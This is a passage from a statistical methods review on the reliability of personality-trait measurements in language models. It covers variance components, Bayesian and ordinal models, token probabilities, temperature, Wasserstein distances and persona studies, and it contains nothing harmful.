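A small overall share of variance can also hide interactions. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played personas of low, moderate and high intensity, and the prompt explained only 0.5% of the variance in self-reported scores. But the low personas averaged 1.2 and the high ones 29, so most of the total variance came from differences in intensity. Among the moderate personas, average scores were 15.1, 21.1 and 19.3 under three kinds of prompt. If the three kinds were equally common, the kind of prompt accounted for about 40% of the variance among moderate personas. The prompt therefore matters little when distinguishing low personas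 from high ones, but it can't be ignored when comparing two moderate ones.

### Bayesian hierarchical models

Bayesian methods start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values of a component are plausible before seeing the data. The data then turn it into a posterior, which describes the values that remain plausible. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, introduced a framework and software package of this kind for AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Their examples mostly concern right and wrong answers, but the same approach works for trait scores:

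score ~ Normal(μ + *m* + *v* + *mv*, σ(*r*))
*m* ~ Normal(0, σ(*m*)), and likewise for *v* and *mv*
σ(*m*), σ(*v*), σ(*mv*) ~ HalfNormal(0.5)

The first line describes a single score, and the second models the effects as draws from normal distributions whose spread is unknown. The third is the prior for that spread. A half-normal distribution is the positive half of a bell curve, so a scale of 0.5 puts 95% of the probability below about 1 point. The full model also needs priors for μ and σ(*r*).

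Because all models share one distribution, the estimate for a model with few responses moves toward the average of the others. Statisticians call this partial pooling, and it makes extreme results from small samples less likely.

Software can't usually solve these equations exactly, so it draws thousands of sets of parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. By default, HiBayES runs four separate chains of draws, discards the first 2,000 draws of each and keeps 2,000 to 4,000. The user then checks that the chains agree, using a statistic called R̂ that is close to 1 when they do.

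Each draw contains a complete set of components, so we can compute G from every draw and report an interval for G. Hardy and Kim obtained intervals for their reliability coefficients this way, and Hardy and colleagues did the same for agents. REML gives a single G unless the researcher adds another procedure, such as refitting the model to simulated data.

The main weakness is that the prior influences the estimates most where the data are weakest. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. On the model's log-odds scale, these averages are 1.78 apart, giving a standard deviation of 1.26. Yet the prior for the standard deviation between domains was a half-normal with a scale of 0.1, which puts 95% of the probability below 0.2.

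With thousands of questions, the data determine the two averages anyway, and those were what Luettgau and colleagues wanted to know. But two domains provide little information about the spread, so a variance component read from this model would be well below what the averages suggest. A prompt component based on three variants would have the same problem. Luettgau and colleagues answer the objection that priors are subjective by noting that researchers state them openly, so others can criticize them. They also recommend simulating data from the prior to see if it is reasonable. For variance components, a researcher should also refit the model with a prior twice as wide, because a noticeable change in G would mean that the data have not determined it.

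Bayesian variance estimates are never negative, because the prior rules out negative values. With a continuous prior like the half-normal, they are never exactly zero either, so a small positive estimate for the prompt component is not evidence that prompts matter.

### Scores at the end of the scale

All three methods treat ratings as ordinary numbers. This works badly when most answers are at one end of the scale, as they may be for agreeableness in models trained to be helpful. A model that answers 5 to nearly every item can't give higher ratings, so a rewording that encourages agreement has almost no visible effect on it.

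The alternative is the threshold model from the second section. With η for the hidden quantity and τₖ for the threshold to reach rating *k*,

P(*Y* ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(η − τₖ))).

Suppose the thresholds for ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and a rewording raises η by 1 for every model. The average rating then rises from 3.00 to 3.48 for a model at η = 0, but only from 4.68 to 4.86 for a model at η = 4. Since variance depends on squared differences, the same rewording produces about a seventh as much variance in the second model, whose scores look more robust to prompts only because they are high.

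The two analyses also give different results for interactions. On the hidden scale, the rewording affects both models equally, so σ²(*mv*) is zero. On the raw scale, it narrows the gap between the models from 1.68 to 1.38 points, and in an analysis of variance about a sixth of the prompt variance would count as interaction. Neither result is wrong, since the rewording changes the size of the gap in points without changing the order of the models.

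For yes-or-no answers, or ratings reduced to "agree" and "disagree", the equivalent is a logit model, which has only one threshold. Hardy and colleagues used one for agents that either solved a task or failed. The noise in a single response has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29, because the noise defines the unit of the hidden scale. A share of variance from a logit model is therefore not comparable with a share from raw scores. At temperature 0 the replicates may be identical, which leaves no noise to set the unit, and the estimated effects can then grow without limit unless a prior constrains them.

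Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied an ordinal model directly to prompt variations. They tested seven LLM judges with four versions of each rating prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Their graded response model is

P(*Y*ₚⱼ ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θⱼ − βₚₖ))),

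where θⱼ is the quality of text or image *j*, which all prompts share. Each prompt *p* has its own thresholds βₚₖ and its own discrimination αₚ, which measures how sharply it separates good from bad. In a trait study, θ would belong to a model or persona. A wording that raises everyone's scores would have lower thresholds, and one that hardly distinguishes models would have a low α.

This separates two prompt effects that analysis of variance would mix, but it leaves out the one that matters most for rankings. Because α is always positive, a higher θ means a higher expected rating under every prompt, so the statistical model can't represent a rewording that moves B above A in agreeableness. To allow for such reversals, a researcher has to add a separate model × variant term.

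Choi and colleagues report two measures. Prompt variation is how much the spread of θ among cases with the same rating varies across the four prompts, and they accept values below 0.10. Marginal reliability is the share of variance in the estimated θ that does not come from estimation uncertainty, and they require at least 0.70. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged images, its prompt variation was at least 1.00 on all six criteria, while its reliability was at least 0.92. The high reliability shows that the fitted model locates the images precisely, but not that the prompts agree. The 0.10 limit is also hard to check with four prompts. If they are a random sample, an observed value of 0.08 is compatible with a true value from about 0.05 to 0.30.

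Unused ratings also cause problems for ordinal models. As Choi and colleagues point out, a judge that only answers 3, 4 or 5 provides data for two thresholds instead of four, so its thresholds are not comparable with those of a judge that uses the whole scale. If a model answers 5 to everything, the data show only that its η is high, not how high. The remedy is to write items that fewer models fully agree with.

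For scores near the middle of the scale, raw and ordinal analyses usually lead to similar conclusions, and raw scores are easier to interpret. For scores near the ends, a researcher should fit both. Claims in points, such as a comparison with a human average, require the raw-scale components. The ordinal components are better for claims about which model is more agreeable, provided the ordinal model includes the interaction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Statistical Models*, the current HiBayES documentation, includes an ordered logistic model for ratings but lists it with the linear models rather than the multilevel ones, so researchers studying traits would probably have to add the random effects themselves.

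## Response distributions: sampling, comparing and reporting them

A response distribution lists how likely a model is to give each possible rating in response to one prompt. Suppose that for the statement "You love to help others", the probabilities of the ratings from 1 to 5 are

*P* = (0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.25).

This distribution has a mean of 3.70 and a variance of 1.21. The replicate component σ²(*r*) is the average of such variances over all models, variants and items. It is 0.20 in the illustrative components, so this model's responses to this item vary unusually widely.

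### Repeated sampling and token probabilities

The simplest way to estimate a response distribution is to send the same prompt many times and count the ratings. This works with any model, but it is imprecise for rare answers. With *n* replicates, an observed share has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true probability. For a rating with a probability of 0.40, the standard error with 80 replicates is about 0.05. A rating with a probability of 0.01 has a 45% chance of never appearing in those 80 replicates.

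The alternative is to read the probabilities from the model. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a number *z*, called a logit, for every token it knows, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If each rating is a single letter or digit, one request gives the whole distribution without sampling noise. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) used this method for personality tests in *The Unsampled Truth*. They multiplied token probabilities when an option symbol consisted of several tokens. They rescaled the five options' probabilities to add up to 1, because most of their models gave 10% to 15% of the probability to other tokens.

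The two methods can disagree because a written answer does not have to begin with the rating. The probability that a model chooses B is the total probability of every reply that amounts to choosing B, including "Sure! I would say B." The first-token probability of "B" covers only the replies that start with "B". If "Sure" has a first-token probability of 0.90 and the five letters share the remaining 0.10, rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to 1 produces a distribution that may be very different from that of the written answers.

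*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gave six models 414 opinion questions and compared the most probable first-token option with the option chosen in the written reply. The two differed for 66.2% of the questions with the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% with the largest. Refusals explained only part of the mismatch. Adding a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" increased the mismatch for most models. The largest Llama 2 then had C as its most probable first token about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

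These models are old, and newer ones may follow format instructions better. But *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems in Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. The study compared eight ways of obtaining survey answers from models that played human respondents. Each question appeared in four formats, with the options as text or letters and in original or reverse order. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement between the formats was 0.27 when answers came from first-token probabilities, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.74 when software restricted written answers to the valid options, and 0.76 when the model answered freely and then classified its own reply.

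Ahnert and colleagues also asked models to state a probability for every option. This reproduced the answers of groups of people well, but it is a poor substitute for sampling in a trait study, because a model might state a 40% chance of choosing 4 and still choose 4 every time.

Token probabilities have two further limits. Some commercial services return only the most likely tokens (20 for OpenAI's, according to Ahnert and colleagues), so unlikely ratings may be missing. Also, a model that reasons before answering can reach different ratings through different chains of reasoning. The probabilities after one chain give the distribution for that chain only, so the researcher still has to sample several chains.

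Written answers are the better default for claims about a chatbot's traits, because they are what users see. Token probabilities take less compute and can replace written answers once a researcher has checked on a sample of items that both methods give similar distributions. *QSTN* (2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to models, makes this check easy because it supports token probabilities as well as restricted and open answers.

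### What temperature does to the distribution

Temperature *T* divides every logit before the softmax:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower values favour the most likely tokens, and higher values even out the differences. For the distribution *P*, this changes the mean as well as the spread:

| Temperature | Probability of a 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
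|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 3.98 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 3.70 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 3.41 | 1.28 |

Many studies choose temperature 0 to remove noise, but it also removes information about uncertainty. A model that picks 4 with a probability of 0.40 gets the same score as one that picks it with a probability of 0.99. Now suppose that another wording of the instruction changes the distribution from *P* to

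*Q* = (0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.10).

The mean falls from 3.70 to 3.15, but 4 is still the most likely rating, so at temperature 0 the rewording seems to have no effect. Conversely, if 4 has a probability of 0.41 and 5 has 0.39, a rewording that swaps the two moves the mean by only 0.02, but the rating at temperature 0 rises from 4 to 5.

A trait study should therefore normally use the temperature at which people use the model, and report it. Researchers cannot always set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not allow this, and instead measures the model's variability by repeating the task.

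### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

The same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, where they should be identical. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports different outputs about a quarter of the time for GPT-4o-mini and less than a tenth of the time for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures measure differences in the text, so repeated single-digit ratings would probably agree more often.

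This happens because computers round numbers, so the order of operations can affect a sum. For example, a computer typically calculates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's blog, the AI company Thinking Machines attributes most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, and it can change the order of the calculations. The company's post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also shows that it is incomplete to blame the many parallel parts of a graphics processor for finishing in an unpredictable order, as is common, because multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on such a processor gives identical results.

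In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside other prompts and recorded the token probabilities. Most hardly changed, but about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was substantial for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. This is because, under softmax, a small change in a token's logit changes its probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.01 at *p* = 0.01.

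Trait items often have several plausible answers, so they are more exposed to this effect than easy factual questions. But Fu and colleagues point out that short answers have fewer tokens at which two runs can diverge. The risk is therefore fairly low for a one-token rating and higher for a long chain of reasoning.

Outputs can vary even with a fixed random seed, because the seed controls the random draws but not the arithmetic. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns users that identical requests may give slightly different outputs. OpenAI also provides a "system fingerprint" to help users track changes. Researchers should record the fingerprint and the date, and repeat some prompts even at temperature 0.

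### The 1-Wasserstein distance

Comparing means can miss important differences between two distributions. A model that always answers 3 and one that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half have the same mean. The 1-Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions. It is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where moving a probability of 0.1 by one rating counts as 0.1. On a five-point scale,

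*W*₁(*P*, *Q*) = Σ |*F*ₚ(*k*) − *F*_Q(*k*)|, summed over *k* = 1 to 4,

where *F*(*k*) is the probability of a rating of *k* or lower. For the two wordings above:

| Rating | *P* | *Q* | *P*, this rating or lower | *Q*, this rating or lower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
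| 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The distance is 0.55 points, which equals the difference between the means because *Q* is lower than *P* at every step. When the differences have mixed signs, the distance is larger than the difference between the means. The distance between the model that always answers 3 and the one that splits between 1 and 5 is 2 points.

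Measures designed for unordered categories are less suitable for rating scales. Total variation distance, which Ahnert and colleagues use for vote choices, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, no matter how far it moves. A change from always answering 4 to always answering 5 therefore counts as much as a change from always answering 1 to always answering 5, although the Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4.

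Sampling noise inflates the distance between two sets of responses, because a distance can't be negative. Two samples of 20 responses each, both drawn from *P*, would be about 0.37 apart on average, and two samples of 200 about 0.12. Before calling the distance between wordings a prompt effect, a researcher should compare it with the distance between repeated samples under one wording.

### Partitioning variation with distances

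A study with many prompts produces many pairwise distances, and the researcher needs to know which parts of the prompt cause them. Anderson (2001) developed a method that suits this problem, originally for ecologists comparing the mix of species at different sites. It uses the fact that the sum of squared distances from a set of points to their centre equals the sum of squared distances between all pairs of points, divided by the number of points. Analysis of variance can therefore work from distances alone, even when there is no sensible way to calculate a centre.

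For *N* observations in groups of *n*, with *d*ᵢⱼ as the distance between observations *i* and *j*, the total and within-group sums of squares are

SS_T = (1/*N*) Σ *d*²ᵢⱼ, over all pairs,
SS_W = (1/*n*) Σ *d*²ᵢⱼ, over pairs in the same group.

The share of variation that the grouping explains is

*R*² = (SS_T − SS_W) / SS_T.

We can check this on the example from the first section, where model A scored 3, 4 and 5 under three variants and model B scored 2, 3 and 4. If each score is a rating that the model gives with certainty, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between two ratings. The squared distances add up to 33 over all 15 pairs and to 12 over the pairs within a model. SS_T is therefore 33/6 = 5.5 and SS_W is 12/3 = 4. Differences between models account for the remaining 1.5, or 27% of the total, as before.

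Anderson tests significance by shuffling the group labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data separate the groups at least as well as the real data. This avoids assuming a normal distribution.

Schwager and colleagues applied the partition to five personas and five versions each of the persona wording, the instruction, the item wording and the option symbols. Each model therefore answered every item under 5⁵ = 3,125 prompts. Only the persona is supposed to affect the answers, so they define the artifact share as

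artifact share = Σ*R*²(other parts) / (Σ*R*²(other parts) + *R*²(persona)).

A value above 50% means the four irrelevant parts together explain more variation than the persona does. This was the case for a substantial share of the items.

The *R*² values are marginal shares, each computed by grouping the prompts by one part and ignoring the others. They need not add up to 100%, and interactions can make the total smaller. When model B's scores are reversed, as in the second section, variants explain none of the variation, and the 73% that models leave unexplained is all interaction, which the artifact share leaves out.

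With Wasserstein distances, the marginal shares can also add up to more than 100%. Suppose that changing the instruction moves a probability of 0.2 from rating 2 to rating 1, and changing the option symbols moves 0.2 from rating 4 to rating 5. Crossing the two changes gives four prompts. Prompts that differ in one part are 0.2 apart, and prompts that differ in both are 0.4 apart. Under the formulas, the instruction then accounts for 67% of the variation and the symbols for another 67%. Researchers should therefore not present marginal shares as parts of a whole. The shares also describe only the prompts in the study and cannot replace variance components in the formulas for G and Phi.

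### The interval for one model's mean

Readers of a trait study usually want a mean and an interval around it. The right width depends on what could have been different. Take one model and a fixed test of *n*ᵢ = 10 items, and suppose that the claim should hold for other wordings of the prompt. The item effects *i* and *mi* are then part of what the test measures, and the remaining sources of error are wordings and replicates:

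SE² = [σ²(*v*) + σ²(*mv*)]/*n*ᵥ + [σ²(*vi*) + σ²(*mvi*)]/(*n*ᵥ*n*ᵢ) + σ²(*r*)/(*n*ᵥ*n*ᵢ*n*ᵣ).

Suppose the researcher uses one variant and collects 8 replicates of each of the 10 items, for 80 responses. The replicate term is 0.20/80 = 0.0025, so the standard error from sampling alone is 0.05. The wording terms add up to 0.02 + 0.06 + (0.03 + 0.12)/10 = 0.095. The total variance is therefore 0.0975, which gives a standard error of 0.31.

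If the researcher instead spreads the 80 responses over eight variants, with one replicate per item, the wording terms shrink to 0.095/8 = 0.0119 and the replicate term remains 0.0025, so the standard error is 0.12.

For a model that scores 3.8, the approximate 95% interval is 3.7 to 3.9 if it accounts only for sampling noise. If it also accounts for differences between prompt wordings, the interval is 3.2 to 4.4 with one variant and 3.6 to 4.0 with eight. A researcher who reported the first interval as if it covered other wordings would be correct about 25% of the time.

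These calculations assume that we know the variance components. With several variants, a researcher can do without them by treating the model's mean under each variant as one observation, as in the earlier calculation for ChatGPT's openness. Suppose the eight means are

3.3, 3.4, 3.7, 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3.

The eight values, one per prompt variant, have an average of 3.8 and a standard deviation of 0.34. Dividing the standard deviation by √8 gives a standard error of 0.12, which already includes replicate noise. With only eight values, the multiplier is 2.36 instead of 1.96, so the 95% interval is 3.51 to 4.09. This shortcut is valid only if the researcher can reasonably treat the variants as a random sample from the universe of prompts.

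### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The interval above holds the ten items fixed. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues make the same distinction for ability tests in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. They define benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

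In generalizability theory, questions are a fixed facet for benchmark accuracy and a random facet for generalized accuracy, so generalized accuracy has wider intervals. When Keller and colleagues tested 22 models, some pairs differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A common shortcut for calculating the standard error is to divide the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. The publication also fits generalized linear mixed models, which include the logit models with random effects described earlier. These models give narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but require more assumptions.

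Both definitions concern the choice of questions. A trait study also has to decide whether to generalize over wordings, and the illustrative components show how much each decision matters:

| Design with 80 responses | Error for new responses only | New wordings too | New wordings and new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 variant, 10 items, 8 replicates | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 8 variants, 10 items, 1 replicate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

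Applying the common shortcut to the ten item averages from one prompt variant would typically give a standard error of 0.21. The actual standard error is 0.05 for a claim about this test with this prompt, and 0.35 for a claim about agreeableness in general. The shortcut underestimates the error for the general claim because all ten items used the same prompt wording, so it misses shifts that affect them together.

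NIST also separates variance between questions from variance within them. The models it tested averaged about 83% on both a set of puzzles about tables and a set of logic questions, but on the table puzzles their performance was more consistent within each question and varied more from one question to another. Two models with the same mean trait score can differ in the same way, with one answering each item consistently but giving opposite answers to different items, and the other giving answers that vary on every item.

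### What to report

For each model and trait, five quantities describe the result much better than a single score. The table uses the eight means above and assumes the researcher repeated some prompts to measure replicate noise.

| Quantity | Example |
|---|---|
| Mean, with an interval that covers other wordings | 3.80 (95% interval 3.51 to 4.09), for these ten items |
| Spread over variants | Standard deviation of the variant means 0.34, or 0.31 without replicate noise; range 3.3 to 4.3 |
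| Spread over replicates | Standard deviation of single responses to the same prompt and item, 0.45 |
| Share of variants on which the claim's direction holds | Above the midpoint of 3 on 8 of 8; above a human average of 3.5 on 6 of 8 |
| Invalid responses | None of 80 |

The researcher should also report the temperature, the exact prompts and the method used to obtain answers. Ahnert and colleagues observe that studies often describe this method poorly.

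The share of variants on which the model scores above the human average shows how consistent the result is across wordings, which the interval does not. In the example, the interval lies just above the human average of 3.5, which supports the claim that the model's average over wordings is higher. But the model scored below 3.5 on two of the eight variants, so anyone who uses a single wording could easily find the opposite. The share is uncertain when there are few variants. Even 8 of 8 is compatible with a true share as low as 63%, and 6 of 8 with anything from 35% to 97%.

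The researcher should count refusals separately from answers in the wrong format, and report both by variant, because one variant may cause most of them. To see how much these invalid responses could change the mean, the researcher can score them all at the lowest rating and then at the highest. If 10% of responses are invalid and the rest average 3.8 on a 1-to-5 scale, the mean could be anywhere from 3.52 to 3.92. A claim that holds at only one end of that range depends on how the model would have answered if it had given valid ratings.

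## What variance decompositions of trait scores have found

The examples so far used invented variance components. Several studies from 2026 have estimated real ones, and their results seem to contradict each other. In one study, personas account for 92% of the variance in scores and prompt formats for half a percent. In another, irrelevant parts of the prompt often affect the answers more than the persona does. The results differ probably mainly because the personas in the first study varied far more on the trait it measured.

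### Two opposite results on personas

*Stable Personas* tested how steadily models play adults with low, moderate or high symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). It used seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompt described the persona in one of three formats: a text, a list of ratings such as "Inattention (6/7)", or a reordered paraphrase of the text. A control condition had no persona. In each conversation, the model described a typical workday and rated itself on 12 items, for a total score from 0 to 36. The researchers ran every combination 50 times and obtained 3,473 usable conversations.

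Three LLM judges also rated the workday descriptions without seeing the persona. Their average ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists on a sample of 20 descriptions. The researchers then split the variance of both scores:

| Source | Self-report | Ratings by the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 92.3% | 89.5% |
| Model | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Prompt format | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Residual | 6.8% | 7.2% |

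They conclude that models produce stable self-reports that fit their personas, and that this holds across models and prompts.

Schwager and colleagues got the opposite result using the artifact share from the previous section, which compares the effects of irrelevant prompt parts with the effect of the persona. They tested 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad. On the Big Five items, two prompts that should have been equivalent gave response distributions 0.50 to 1.05 points apart on average, depending on the model. The artifact share was above 50% for most items in most models. On the Dark Triad, the median share was between 80% and 100% for most models.

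The personas in the two studies differ greatly in how much they reveal about the traits being measured. The high-symptom ADHD description mentions careless mistakes, unfinished projects and restlessness, which almost gives the model the answers to a questionnaire on ADHD symptoms. One of Schwager's personas is a 28-year-old who enjoys street photography, yoga and DIY projects and puts off reviewing her finances. A reader could guess that she is open to new experiences, but not whether she starts quarrels or likes to manipulate people, which the two questionnaires also cover. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that weak trait content in the personas may have made the artifacts look more dominant.

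### How far apart the personas are

Like G, a share of variance depends on which objects the study includes, in this case which personas. Suppose we move the average scores of all personas toward the overall average, until their distances from it are a fraction *k* of what they were. The variance between personas is then *k*² times as large. With *P* for the original persona variance and *N* for all other variance,

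persona share = *k*²*P* / (*k*²*P* + *N*).

In *Stable Personas*, *P* is 92.3% of the original variance and *N* is 0.3 + 0.5 + 6.8 = 7.6%. If the persona averages were a quarter as far apart and *N* stayed the same, *P* would fall to 92.3/16 = 5.8, and the persona share would fall to 5.8/(5.8 + 7.6), or 43%. The table gives the same calculation for other distances.

| Distance between persona averages | Lowest and highest average | Persona share | Prompt format share |
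|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 1.2 and 29.0 | 92% | 0.5% |
| Half | 8.7 and 22.6 | 75% | 1.6% |
| A quarter | 12.4 and 19.3 | 43% | 3.7% |
| A tenth | 14.6 and 17.4 | 11% | 5.9% |

Every row uses the same noise, which assumes that the models play each persona equally steadily. But the noise would probably grow as the personas moved toward the middle of the scale. The standard deviation was 1.5 points for the low persona, which has little room to score lower, and 4.0 points for the moderate one. If all personas varied as much as the moderate one, the persona share at a quarter of the distance would be about 32% instead of 43%.

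The study's own data show the same effect. The moderate persona averaged 18.5 points and the control condition 14.7. If we include only these two conditions, in equal numbers, the difference between them accounts for just 17% of the variance.

For two groups of equal size, the share follows from Cohen's *d*, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Each average lies half the difference from the overall average, so

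share = *d*² / (*d*² + 4).

The high and low ADHD personas score 13.1 standard deviations apart, so the difference between them accounts for 98% of the variance in their scores. The moderate persona and the control condition score 0.9 standard deviations apart, so their difference accounts for 17%.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found similarly large gaps on the Big Five. They built 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, such as age, country, political ideology and hobbies, assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of every trait, and tested eight models. In the models that followed these levels best, with a rank correlation above 0.9, the high and low personas were on average more than 6 standard deviations apart. In Qwen3-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, they were 13.7 apart. The first gap corresponds to a share of variance above 90%, and the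 second to 98%.

Xiao and colleagues call this polarization, because groups of people usually differ by only 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations on the Big Five. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody selects those groups for the trait. If we divided people into thirds by a normally distributed trait and measured it perfectly, the top and bottom thirds would be about 4 standard deviations apart, which is still far less than 13.7. A very large persona share can therefore mean that a model exaggerates its personas.

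Differences within a persona can be much smaller than differences between personas. *Do AI Personas Grow?* (2026) measured the Big Five traits of 100 personas before and after life events. The initial trait scores had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, while the changes after an event typically had a standard deviation of only 0.19, some of which is probably noise. The variance between personas was therefore about 14 times the variance of their changes. If both the initial scores and the changes had the relative error variance of 0.0845 from the illustrative study, G would be 0.85 for the scores and 0.30 for the changes.

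Artifact shares depend on the personas in the same way. Suppose the persona explains 20% of the variation on an item and the four irrelevant prompt parts together explain 30%, so the artifact share is 30/(30 + 20), or 60%. If the personas were twice as far apart, the persona variation would be four times as large, and the artifact share would fall to 30/(30 + 80), or 27%. Schwager's results are therefore good evidence that hobbies and jobs are too weak a signal for these models and questionnaires, but they don't measure how much prompt noise there is in general.

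### Paraphrases, strategies and item order

The prompts matter as much as the personas. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and collecting 100 responses per model and prompt. An automated scorer rated the ideas' originality from 1 to 5, and the number of ideas gave a fluency score. The study is a rare case in which models are the object of measurement and the analysis includes the model × prompt interaction, though the task is not a personality questionnaire.

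The ten prompts explained 36% of the variance in originality, but five of them were deliberate strategies for improving the ideas, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. The other five were a baseline prompt and four minor variations of it: a rewording, a format change, reordered sentences and a version with many typos. The last column below shows our own analysis of variance for the baseline and its variations, based on the means and standard deviations in the paper.

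| Source | Fluency, all prompts | Originality, all prompts | Originality, baseline and minor variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 51% | 41% | about 67% |
| Prompt | 4% | 36% | about 10% |
| Model × prompt | 11% | 12% | about 6% |
| Replicate | 34% | 11% | about 18% |

Without the strategies, the prompt share of originality falls from 36% to about 10%. Even this may be too high for changes of wording alone, because the rewording asks for ideas that "go beyond typical uses" and produced the highest average of the five prompts (3.63, compared with 3.49 for the baseline). Typing errors had almost no effect, with an average of 3.48.

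In a D study using the originality components, a single response to one prompt gives a G of 0.64 for ranking models across all ten kinds of prompt. Collecting 100 responses to that prompt raises G only to 0.77, while collecting one response to each of ten prompts raises it to 0.95. Adding prompts helps more because of the interaction between model and prompt. For example, Grok 4.1 had the highest originality of all 12 models with the "most creative person" prompt but came eleventh when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

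The results come from a single task, so they do not show whether the same models would give original answers about another object, such as a brick. The replicate share for fluency is also hard to interpret, because the number of ideas varies much more for some models than for others. Its standard deviation was 0.6 for Gemini 3 Pro under one prompt and 188 for GPT-5.1 under another. Haase and colleagues note that a statistical model for counts would suit this score better.

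For the PERSIST project, reported in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) tested models with the items in 250 random orders. Each time, they gave the 44 Big Five and 27 Dark Triad items one at a time in a single conversation, so that earlier answers stayed visible. Another experiment used 100 paraphrases of each item. The temperature was 0 except in the tests of reasoning. The abstract reports 25 open models, but the methods section lists 29, including two closed Claude models. The tests of paraphrasing and conversation history compared 19 models below 50 billion parameters with only four larger ones.

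Tosato and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each item's ratings across runs. It was above 0.3 even for models with more than 400 billion parameters. They conclude that current models may lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour.

A model that rates an item 4 in 90% of the orders and 5 in the other 10% has a standard deviation of 0.3. The illustrative components use a larger standard deviation, 0.48, for a model's rating of an item across prompt variants. The effect on a trait score depends on whether the items move together. The Big Five Inventory has nine agreeableness items. If each has a standard deviation of 0.3 and they vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1, but if they all rise and fall together, it stays at 0.3.

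PERSIST does not compare this spread with the differences between models, so it is also not a variance decomposition. Tosato and colleagues did not give people the same items in many orders, so their results cannot show that models are less consistent than people. The results do show that researchers should not rely on one item order when a model sees the whole questionnaire.

Tosato and colleagues also tested whether the ratings were unstable because some items describe experiences that a model may not have. They rewrote such items for language models, for example changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects". Ratings of the new items varied about as much as those of the originals, which ruled out this explanation.

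In Schwager's study, the wording of the items and personas usually mattered less than the task instruction and the option symbols. The Llama models were especially sensitive to the symbols and the Qwen models to the instruction. Researchers can easily vary or standardize the symbols, which have nothing to do with personality. But a study that tests only paraphrases, such as the second PERSIST experiment, can miss the largest source of noise.

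Some of the variants are questionable. One version of the 28-year-old's description adds that she puts "human connection above all else" and struggles financially, which could reasonably change her answers. But the persona wordings had some of the smallest effects in the study, so this does not explain the high artifact shares.

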